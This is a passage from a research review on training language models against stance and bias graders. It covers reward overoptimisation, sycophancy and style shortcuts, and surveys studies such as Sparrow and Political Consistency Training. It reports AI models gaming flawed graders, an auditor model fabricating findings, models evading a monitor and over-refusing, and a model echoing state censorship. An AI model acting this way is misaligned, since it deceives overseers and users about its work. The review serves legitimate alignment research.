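The exponential solution shows how a policy exploits a grader's mistakes, but not how much quality it loses by doing so. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this loss in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their graders were reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They built all their models on OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which is now very old.

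Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters, called the gold model, instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then trained policies to raise a proxy's score and tracked the gold score as well. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

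For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The original writes α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula returns to zero, meaning the policy is no better than when it started, at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The fit probably fails very close to the start, where the formula implies an infinitely steep rise.

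Larger proxies gave better results. The constant a barely changed with the proxy's size, so the improvement came from a smaller b, which means a later and higher peak. This is a concern for anyone who chose a stance classifier because it is small. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much fresh data improved it substantially. The 2,000 threshold may not hold for a classifier that starts from a well-suited encoder. The result on repetition is more likely to apply to stance classifiers, and it is a reason to generate varied synthetic examples rather than train longer on a few.

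A larger policy gained less from the training, perhaps because it started out better, but it didn't overoptimise more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds for stance classifiers, a developer can use the penalty to limit the damage from a bad grader but can't expect it to steer the policy towards better answers.

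Quality probably fell because the proxies had systematic faults that the policy learned to exploit. Random noise in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. If a proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, and the noise varied as much as quality did, half of any gain in score would be a gain in quality. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but under simple assumptions about the noise it would never fall. A stance classifier with a systematic fault would score whole types of answer too highly, such as the smooth dodges described above.

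*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these findings to methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. It found the same rise and fall in quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, and Gao's formula fitted the results well. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is only weak evidence for the logarithm in Gao's formula. Smaller models in particular tended to learn that longer answers win, but correcting for length didn't cure overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The effect of data is even less settled, since Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

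Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, for example, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, with a large model as the judge. They first rewarded each investigation with a separate score, and the auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to fool. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with no hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

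A stance classifier normally scores answers one at a time, like the rewards that failed there. It is unclear whether comparing pairs of answers would make it more robust, but the second lesson seems easy to apply. Training only on questions with a real dispute would teach the policy to present two sides on every question, so the training data should also include questions where the evidence points one way and a plain answer is correct.

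### Which other traits change?

Gao's formula describes overall quality. A developer who rewards balance will also want to know how training affects particular habits that the reward doesn't target, such as hedging. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying such effects. Apollo, a safety research organisation, wrote the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

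The framework starts with how often a model shows a trait and quantifies the training pressures that make the trait more or less common. Apollo Research tested it across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It focuses mainly on misaligned traits. Arguments about why these traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and Apollo Research hopes that measurements will give people who disagree something to test. Knowing which pressure is responsible should also let developers remove the cause instead of correcting the trait afterward.

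A separate paper, the one by Soubki and colleagues, has a simple equation that shows how accounting of this general kind can work. They borrowed it from evolutionary biology, where George Price used it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that can be read off the text of an answer, it is

change in trait = covariance(probability after ÷ probability before, trait)

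In the toy policy from earlier, suppose answers C and D contain hedges and answers A and B don't. Before the step, half the policy's answers are hedged. After it, 38.6% are, based on the unrounded probabilities of C and D. The probability ratios are about 1.40 and 1.06 for the unhedged answers and 0.81 and 0.74 for the hedged ones. Their covariance with hedging is −0.114, which equals the drop from 50% to 38.6%.

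Hedging fell because the hedged answers happened to score lower, although the reward had no explicit term for it. There are two possible reasons for the lower scores. The classifier might treat words like "reportedly" as a sign of evasion, or C and D might have been worse answers because they never mentioned the shooting, and also happened to be hedged. The covariance between hedging and score is the same in both cases, but the first calls for a better classifier and the second may need no correction. A decomposition that separated these pressures would be very useful. A simple test in the meantime is to delete the hedges from C and D and score them again. If the scores rise sharply although the content is otherwise the same, the classifier is penalising the wording.

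Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, using an answer key instead of a classifier to reward only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, the effect was near zero. This is probably because random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so following the suggestions earned more reward than guessing only when they were right more often than that. The equation's estimate of the total change came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

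This reward was correct, but the model still learned a bad habit from it. The same could happen with a stance classifier that scores balance perfectly, if the balanced answers in training usually shared some other feature. For example, if most of the training questions concerned well-documented events, confident answers would usually deserve their high scores, and the model might learn to sound just as confident when there is little evidence.

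The equation explains a change after the fact but doesn't predict the next one, because the covariance itself shifts as the policy does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast. Its developers predicted how behaviours would evolve from two measurements taken before reinforcement learning began: how common a behaviour was, and how much better than the alternatives it scored under the reward. The push on a behaviour in each batch is proportional to

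share of answers showing it × average advantage of those answers

One study compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. Prevalence before training was informative on its own, but prevalence could change dramatically during training, and combining the initial value with the study's other measurement gave better predictions.

If this holds for sensitive questions, rare behaviours will increase slowly at first even when the reward strongly favours them. A balanced answer that appears in 2% of samples with an average advantage of 1.5 gets a push of 0.03. Hedging in the toy example, which appears in 50% of samples with an average advantage of about −0.91, gets a push of −0.46, about fifteen times as strong. A model that almost always refuses to discuss Tiananmen could therefore stop hedging on other subjects well before it learns to answer that question. A developer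 could check for this risk before training by sampling answers from the starting model, scoring them, and seeing whether the hedged ones score lower.

When such a check finds a problem, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, which here would mean penalising the loss of justified hedges. But this adds a second detector to the reward, and the policy can exploit its mistakes as it does the first one's. Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested penalties from a monitor with systematic errors on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The models learned to misbehave in ways the monitor didn't detect. Cloud's alternative keeps the monitor out of the reward. When the monitor flags an answer, the training step can change only a separate set of added parameters, which the developer deletes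 after training. This reduced or stopped the unwanted behaviour and kept the improvement on the intended task. A developer with an imperfect stance classifier could try the same method, using the classifier to decide which parameters a suspect answer can change instead of how much reward it earns.

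## What happened when models were trained against stance and bias graders?

No public experiment isolates the effect of using a small stance classifier as the reward. The two closest studies used larger graders to reward neutral or even-handed answers, and the trained models scored much better than their starting models. In one study, however, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning began.

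### Early graders based on written rules

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022, is an early example of training against a classifier that checks answers for specific faults. DeepMind wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats, stereotypes and pretending to be human. It paid people to try to make the chatbot break a particular rule and to judge whether it had. DeepMind then trained a classifier on those judgements to estimate the probability that an answer broke a given rule. The classifier and the chatbot were both versions of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

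The reward combined this classifier's output with the score of another model that predicted which answers people would prefer. Training used an actor-critic method, which learns to estimate the expected reward and reinforces answers that beat the estimate. After training, people who tried to trick Sparrow got it to break a rule 8% of the time, about a third of the rate for Chinchilla with only a prompt. DeepMind also found that Sparrow could follow the rules and still show biases across many answers. A classifier that scores one answer at a time can't detect such a pattern.

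OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, from 2024, came closer to the synthetic method. OpenAI wrote short statements that could be true or false of an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". A large prompted model estimated the probability of each statement, and a simple formula combined the estimates:

reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the probability that a statement is true of the answer, and each w is that statement's weight. To fit the weights, OpenAI had a language model write ideal, mediocre and unacceptable answers to the same request, then chose weights that ranked the better answers higher. OpenAI took the helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model and trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an earlier algorithm related to GRPO.

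OpenAI compared the resulting policy with one whose safety training relied on human labels. The new policy scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding both unsafe answers and needless refusals, while the human-label policy scored 91.7. The human-label policy was safe but refused too many harmless requests.

This shows that synthetic answers with labels fixed in advance can tune a working reward. But they tuned only a few weights, and the reward still relied on a large model to read the answers. The rules also concerned when and how to refuse, so the result is little evidence about detecting slant.

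### Training for a neutral point of view

In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained Google's PaLM 2 to answer questions on disputed subjects in a style adapted from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Their grader was the full PaLM 2 model with about 4 million added parameters, trained on 300 answers that people had written and rated.

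Four writers from three countries and with different religious backgrounds wrote the answers on 89 topics, including abortion and zoos. For a neutral answer, a writer researched the arguments and revised the draft until the other writers approved it, usually after one to three rounds of comments. The writers also wrote deliberately slanted answers, some for positions they disagreed with. Three to five annotators then rated each answer from 0 to 5, and answers that averaged 3 or more counted as neutral.

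On lowering the American drinking age, for example, an indignant complaint that 18-year-olds can buy a gun but not a drink scored 0. A calm answer that gave only the case for lowering the age scored 2. An answer that explained both the health argument for 21 and the legal argument for 18 scored 4.33. The grader could therefore learn to mark down one-sided answers even when their tone is calm, which a classifier trained only on crude examples of slant might fail to do.

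The first drafts of three neutral answers took one to two hours. At that rate, drafting the 172 answers that counted as neutral would take about 60 to 115 hours, plus revision and rating. That is little work for a company training a language model, so the time it takes people to write examples doesn't force a developer to use synthetic ones.

The training used LoRA, which leaves a model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The team first fine-tuned the policy to imitate the 132 best answers, then ran 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning to raise the grader's score. For the test, they put 119 topics, 30 of them new, into ten question templates to make 1,190 questions. They prompted Gemini 1.5, a large model, to judge whether each answer was neutral, and used other prompted raters to check for supporting details and oversimplification.

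The table gives percentages for models that also received a written instruction defining the neutral style.

| Training | Neutral, training topics | Neutral, new topics | Supporting details, new topics | Oversimplified, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 79.7 | 30.7 | 57.0 |
| None, but the grader picks the best of ten answers | 87.1 | 86.3 | 69.3 | 15.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.6 | 84.3 | 49.3 | 19.0 |
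| Fine-tuning only | 96.9 | 97.7 | 66.0 | 31.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 9.3 |
| The same two stages, changing all parameters | 96.8 | 95.0 | 62.9 | 38.2 |

Over all 1,190 questions, reinforcement learning raised the share of neutral answers from 97.06%, for the fine-tuned model, to 99.08%, reducing the number of answers that failed the test from 35 to 11. Gemini, the rater, disagreed with the human label on 5% of the 300 rated answers, which is more than the two-point gain. Its mistakes may have been concentrated on borderline answers, but the gain is still too small to measure reliably with this rater.

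The finer measures are better evidence that reinforcement learning helped. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60.25% to 85.21%, and the share free of oversimplification rose from 68.74% to 91.43%. These two features best distinguished adequate neutral answers from excellent ones in the human-rated set. The raters were again prompted models, but differences of more than 20 points are unlikely to be noise.

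Most of the gain in neutrality came from the written instruction and fine-tuning. PaLM 2 gave neutral answers about 40% of the time without the instruction and 80% with it. Fine-tuning on 132 good answers raised the rate to 97%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 99%. Reporting only the overall rise from 40% to 99% would greatly overstate the effect of the reward.

Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage did worse than generating ten answers and keeping the one the grader scored highest. Both methods used the same grader, so its scores evidently could identify better answers, but training didn't make the policy produce them reliably. Picking the best of ten would also be a quick first test for a stance classifier. If the answers the classifier scores highest are no better than average, training against it is unlikely to work.

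Hoffmann and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the training topics and new ones for their best model. Training all of the model's parameters worked less well, since 84% of answers on training topics had supporting details but only 63% of those on new topics did. With just 300 examples, training only a few parameters seems to have been safer.

However, the new topics were also American controversies, such as charter schools and voter identification laws, and the questions used the same ten templates. The researchers excluded subjects with a scientific consensus, and their definition of neutrality deliberately gave widespread moral positions the same standing as peer-reviewed studies. The results therefore don't show how the model would handle the Beijing question, where treating both sides equally would be false balance. Some of the topics did come close to this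 problem, including alternative medicine and teaching creationism in schools.

The reward did not check facts either. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the trained model still made things up, and they doubt that such a small training set could prevent this. In one of their published examples, about gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party), the model trained with reinforcement learning stated that the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that partisan gerrymandering "is not unconstitutional". The Court actually ruled that federal courts could not decide such claims. The fine-tuned model made a similar mistake but gave no date. A rater looking for supporting details would prefer the version with the date, although it is no more accurate.

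### Training for consistent treatment of both sides

Users sometimes ask for only one side of an issue. When a user who opposed online anonymity asked for arguments against it, the fine-tuned PaLM 2 also gave arguments for it, as its training examples had taught it to do. In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety introduced Political Consistency Training in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. This method instead aims for a model that makes the case against socialism on request, and an equally strong case against capitalism for someone who asks for that.

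The method targets bias that is hard to see in any single answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and gave a long list of harms. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique that carefully separated the religion from extremists. Either answer might be defensible alone, but the difference between them favours one religion. DeepMind's rule classifier could not detect this kind of pattern.

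The grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro with written instructions, including a list of 38 subtle manipulation techniques. One is to write that allies "stated" something and opponents "claimed" it. The researchers did not train the grader, but they used synthetic examples to set its scale. For each topic, Gemini wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and another with a subtle right-wing slant. The grader scored each new answer from 1 to 5 between these two anchors, with 3 as balanced.

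The policy was Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, trained with GRPO and LoRA. The topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the 1,000 training prompts took the form "Tell me about [topic]," and the grader scored those answers for slant. The other half asked how good or bad a particular position or person was, and the grader scored those answers only for helpfulness.

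To discourage fence-sitting, the multiplied scores for balance and helpfulness on the "Tell me about" prompts gave these rewards:

| Slant | Broken output | Fence-sitting | Substantive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A balanced but empty answer gets 4 points, while a substantive answer with some slant gets 6. A policy that starts out giving empty answers therefore gets a higher reward for saying more, even if its answers are not yet fully balanced. An empty answer still scores higher than a strongly slanted one, so this scoring doesn't remove every incentive to be vague. On the helpfulness prompts, the reward ranged from −4 for the least helpful answers, such as refusals, to 2 for the most helpful.

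The main test contained 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, the researchers asked the model to describe both subjects as good, bad, right and wrong, wording each request five ways, which made 1,000 paired requests. Sentiment Consistency measures how similarly the model frames the two subjects in a pair. Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency is the average helpfulness of the individual answers. The researchers used GPT-5.5 for these judgements so that the policy would not be tested by the same model that had graded it during training.

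| Measure | Before | After | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% | 1% |

The gain in Sentiment Consistency depends partly on the judge. It was 41 points with GPT-5.5, 39 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The trained model had the highest average of the two consistency scores under all four judges, so the improvement is probably real, but the headline figure comes from the judge that showed the largest gain.

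The policy also improved on wordings that differed from its training prompts. The helpfulness training prompts closely matched one of the five test wordings, "Tell me how good/bad X is". With "Argue that", Sentiment Consistency was 60.5% and Helpfulness Consistency was 96.1%, both close to the overall averages. Asking for evidence gave a lower Sentiment Consistency of 52.2%, still far above the original model's 17.8%.

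The paper argues that both halves of the training are necessary because rewarding balanced framing alone would make the model cautious about everything, while rewarding helpfulness alone would make it argue whatever the user asked for. This is plausible, but the main results include no scores for models trained on only one half, or for a model trained with the balance and helpfulness points added instead of multiplied. Without these comparisons, it is impossible to tell how much the guard against noncommittal answers contributed.

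A test of Claude Opus 4.7 offers some indirect support. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to the prompt raised the model's Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%, leaving the average almost unchanged. The guard is meant to prevent this kind of trade-off, though prompting may affect a model differently than training does.

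A more basic objection is that equal treatment is only right if the two subjects deserve it. One pair in the test is Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, and Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who has denied the Holocaust. Accurate criticism of each man need not be equally harsh, but a judge that checks for symmetry could penalise the difference. The list of manipulation techniques includes false balance, which may reduce this risk but can't remove it, because the measure still starts from the researchers' choice of pairs.

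The anchors raise a similar problem during training, because whatever falls between them counts as balanced. In an audit of four candidate models for writing anchors, 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were distinct enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 often wrote left-leaning and right-leaning answers that were nearly the same. The paper acknowledges that a policy would inherit any asymmetry in its anchors. A stance classifier trained on synthetic examples could have the same fault, which would be harder to find because the examples would not be visible in the grader's prompt.

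Training also changed behaviour that the reward did not directly target. The model's choices between policy proposals moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where simulated preferences put Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Rewarding direct help did not strip out the other side's arguments in this case. The share of answers that volunteered them on Anthropic's test rose slightly, from 39% to 43%, but that measure doesn't show whether the model kept its justified hedges.

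### Fine-tuning without a classifier reward

A developer can also try to reduce slant through fine-tuning, without scoring the policy's own answers. Harris, Corra and colleagues describe one such method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026). They asked whether a model could learn from slanted examples without becoming slanted itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers from four political positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers and labeled each prompt with the position its answer came from. At test time they changed the label to "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. They hoped the model had learned to associate slant with the original labels and would drop it when the label changed.

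The evaluation used 1,350 pairs of requests from Anthropic's even-handedness test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. Two comparison models used the same slanted answers, one with no labels and one with shuffled labels.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted data, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted data, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
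| Slanted data, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

Correct labels undid just under half of the damage from the slanted data. Shuffled labels had no such effect, so the improvement didn't come just from adding words to the prompt. But the original model was more even-handed than any of the trained ones, so the method is useful mainly to someone who can't avoid slanted training data. Harris and colleagues treat their results as directional, because the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the answers and may have favoured familiar writing.

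The idea may be more useful for a developer with a faulty grader. In a separate experiment, Harris and colleagues used PPO to train a model to check sums, with a reward that partly depended on agreeing with users' wrong answers. They told the model in each prompt how easily the evaluator could be swayed, then described a strict evaluator at test time. This cut the model's rate of wrongly agreeing from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, but the results were erratic, and in three of the nine runs the model failed to learn the difference between evaluators. A developer who knew that a stance classifier missed smoothly worded evasions could try the same approach, but it would not help with faults the developer hadn't noticed.

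Perplexity, an American search company, used a classifier to select training questions rather than to reward answers when it made R1 1776, its February 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to find users' questions about those topics, collected about 40,000 prompts, and fine-tuned the model on factual answers to them. It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language models as judges, and presented it as uncensored.

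At least one user found an exception. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, iliang posted a complaint titled *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*. When the model was asked in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country, its visible reasoning mentioned the need for neutrality, but then included instructions to avoid words such as "country" and "president" and to answer in line with the Chinese government's position. The final answer was that Taiwan had been an inseparable part of China since ancient times and that reunification was historically inevitable.

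Another user replied that nothing in this was obviously incorrect and quoted joint statements by the United States and China. But in the quoted passages, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, which is weaker than asserting it. The answer also condemned "separatist" acts and expressed confidence in reunification, although the reply argued that it made no evaluative or critical statements. The answer was slanted by any of the definitions used for stance classifiers.

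One conversation can't show how often this happened, but it fits the CEIAS test results, where GLM-5 failed far more often in Mandarin than in English. Perplexity's training prompts were multilingual, so including several languages was not enough to prevent the problem.

### What developers disclose about their own rewards

A 2024 Anthropic post about Claude's character describes a method close to the one this design calls for. Claude writes user messages relevant to a desired trait, produces several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic then trains a preference model, a learned grader, on these rankings. People choose the traits and check their effects, but the training data is synthetic.

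In a November 2025 post on political bias, Anthropic confirmed that it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers closer to a set of chosen traits. In one of the published traits, Claude tries to answer so that a reader couldn't identify it as conservative or liberal. A vague answer could satisfy this trait as well as a balanced one, so the effect of the reward depends heavily on how the trait is combined with the others. The posts don't give the grader's size, its accuracy on political answers or the weight of each trait. They also don't compare Claude with a version trained without the political traits, so we can't tell from Claude's scores on bias tests what this reward contributed.

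OpenAI discloses more detail about its aims than about its training rewards. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, sets goals for neutrality under the heading "Seek the truth together". A developer could turn such goals into instructions for a prompted judge, labels for a classifier or guidance for human raters, and these methods might produce quite different models.

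Aleph Alpha, whose benchmark of Chinese models appeared earlier, would be a natural candidate for using a stance classifier as a reward. According to *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026), the company used other developers' models to prepare some of the training data for Kolibri-1, its 78-billion-parameter model. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, labelled data for quality filters. Aleph Alpha then filtered the training data for the political bias that such models can have.

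Kumar's account of filtering doesn't establish that Kolibri-1 was trained with a stance reward. A company could use one classifier both to filter training text and to reward answers, but filtering with it doesn't show that the company also used it as a reward.

### How close the public cases come

The cases above contain all the parts of the design, but no case combines them.

| Case | Grader or classifier | What it learned from | Use in training |
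|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Rule classifier with 70 billion parameters | Human judgements | Reward |
| Rule-Based Rewards | Large prompted model with fitted weights | Synthetic answers, for the weights only | Reward, mainly for handling refusals |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | PaLM 2 with about 4 million trained parameters | 300 answers written and rated by people | Reward |
| Political Consistency Training | Large prompted model | No task-specific training, but synthetic anchors | Reward |
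| R1 1776 | Classifier of questions, size not given | Topics chosen by experts | Selecting questions for fine-tuning |
| Claude's character training | Preference model, size not given | Claude's rankings of its own answers | Reward |

Claude's character training may be the closest match, but without a comparison model we can't tell what the reward achieved. Hoffmann and colleagues did separate the effect of their reward from that of fine-tuning, though their grader was a large model that had learned from people. Their result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make neutral answers more detailed, but it can't show that a classifier with a few hundred million parameters, trained on machine-written answers, would give equally useful scores.

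*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) isolates a grader's effect more cleanly. A reward model with an adjustable political lean picks one answer to each prompt from a pool of candidates, and a policy is fine-tuned on the picks. The prompts, supplementary data and training settings stay the same when the lean changes, so the training sets differ only in the answers picked. The project also examines whether bias that a reward model learned from its own training data passes to the policies. However, a stance classifier could work well for selecting fine-tuning answers and still fail under the stronger optimization pressure of reinforcement learning.

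## Why can a model learn the style of an honest answer without the substance?

A classifier learns whatever separates its labelled examples. If the balanced examples also share a tone, the classifier can label them correctly by detecting the tone. A policy can then raise its reward by adopting that tone while leaving out the facts. The evidence for this comes from other kinds of grader, mostly learned reward models and large judge models, but the way synthetic examples are made gives a particular reason to expect the problem in stance classifiers too.

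### How a label gets tied to a style

The link between style and label starts in the prompt used to generate the examples. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) gives a typical template for film reviews, "Write a {label} review for the movie {title}", followed by an outline of the plot. A language model that receives thousands of nearly identical requests tends to respond in nearly identical ways. When asked for balanced answers about Tiananmen, it might always open with a plain statement and then give figures. When asked for evasive ones, it might always open with "This is a complex topic" and continue for three paragraphs. These habits would then predict the label even though they aren't part of its definition.

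*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how heavily a small classifier can depend on style. The classifiers sorted messages to chatbots, such as a trip planner, by what the user wanted. When all the training messages were machine-written, the average F1 on two chosen classes was 0.84. It fell to 0.38 when human-written messages replaced the machine-written ones in every other class, even though the examples for the two chosen classes stayed the same. The classifier had apparently learned that a machine-like style meant one of those two classes.

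The Duluth classifier's training data had a similar mixture. All of its ambivalent answers came from real interviews, while Gemini generated 1,684 of the 2,040 clear non-replies. The classifier could have learned that text in Gemini's style is never ambivalent, which may be one reason Gemini's examples raised its score on the 308-item test set by only 0.02.

Synthetic data still often works well. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), a simple classifier trained entirely on synthetic text matched or beat open language models prompted without examples, on every task except sentiment. That exception is a concern for stance classifiers because judging stance is probably more like judging sentiment than sorting texts by subject.

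### A toy classifier

Suppose a classifier has only two inputs. One, c, is 1 if the answer contains the requested information and 0 if it doesn't. The other, s, is 1 if the style is direct and 0 if it is roundabout. The score for "balanced" is

score = sigmoid(2c + 3s − 2)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here are four invented answers to the Beijing question.

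| Answer | c | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Troops fired on protesters. The government counted 200 to 300 dead, and other estimates are higher." | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| "Let me be completely straight with you. What happened that night was real, and it mattered." | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "Accounts do vary, and it may help to bear that in mind, but soldiers fired on protesters and probably killed several hundred people or more." | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
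| "This is a complex topic, and there are many perspectives one might wish to consider." | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

If the generator wrote every informative example in a direct style and every evasive example in a roundabout one, the training data contain only the top and bottom rows. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every example correctly.

Because c and s are always equal in this data, a classifier that scores examples by 2c + 3s gives the same scores as one that ignores style and uses 5c. So neither this data nor a test set from the same generator can show that the first classifier relies on style.

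Which one training produces depends on how easily the encoder can represent each feature. Suppose both weights start at zero and the encoder represents style about 22% more strongly than content. Gradient descent then gives style a weight 1.22 times as large as content's. Because the style signal is also 1.22 times as large, style ends up with about 1.5 times the influence, which is the 2-to-3 split in the formula. A real encoder may well favour style by more than this, since it can recognise an opening phrase without working out whether the answer addresses the question.

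The middle rows start to matter when the policy produces answers like them. The direct but empty answer scores 0.23 higher than the informative but roundabout one. In the KL-penalised solution with β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the empty answer rather than the informative one by about 10.

Although the top row still scores highest, the outcome also depends on what the starting model tends to produce. Suppose 70% of its answers are like the bottom row, 20% are direct but empty, 9% are informative but roundabout, and 1% are both direct and informative. In the same solution, 66% of answers are direct but empty and 30% are direct and informative. The average score rises from 0.28 to 0.79, but two thirds of the answers still don't mention the shooting. With the classifier that ignores style, more than 99% of answers would be informative.

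### Graders that reward surface features

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter language models against learned reward models on three datasets, and the answers got longer on all three. On one set of general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

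They then discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges may also have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain why the length-only policy did nearly as well, because its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the other policy's.

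One of the three datasets, RLCD, was synthetic. A language model wrote both the good and bad answers as instructed, for example after being told to be unhelpful. Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by balancing the data so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. This brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero on the two datasets with human preferences, but only lowered it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Balancing a known feature may therefore not stop a grader from relying on it, perhaps because the longer synthetic answers also shared other features.

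The later paper *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested features that are closer to evasion. It used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that each exaggerated one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority about which version was better 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it helps with weight and supports health. A stance classifier with the same preference for vague answers would reward evasion when it should penalize it.

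The reward models exaggerated small imbalances in their training data. For instance, when only one of two answers used jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. In a synthetic dataset, a feature might coincide with the preferred label nearly 100% of the time, giving a grader a much larger imbalance to exaggerate.

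Developers have fixed some of these faults in newer reward models and overcorrected others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older one scored long-winded answers higher. Several leading ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, scored shorter answers higher, and sometimes rated a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also scored a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer prefixed with "I'm not entirely sure". The plain phrasing corresponds to the style term in the toy classifier, and it raised the score even when the content was false.

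Fein and colleagues also found that rewards varied with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. If a single model writes all of a stance classifier's examples, the classifier could learn to associate that model's style of balanced writing with balance itself.

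### Political lean in graders trained on facts

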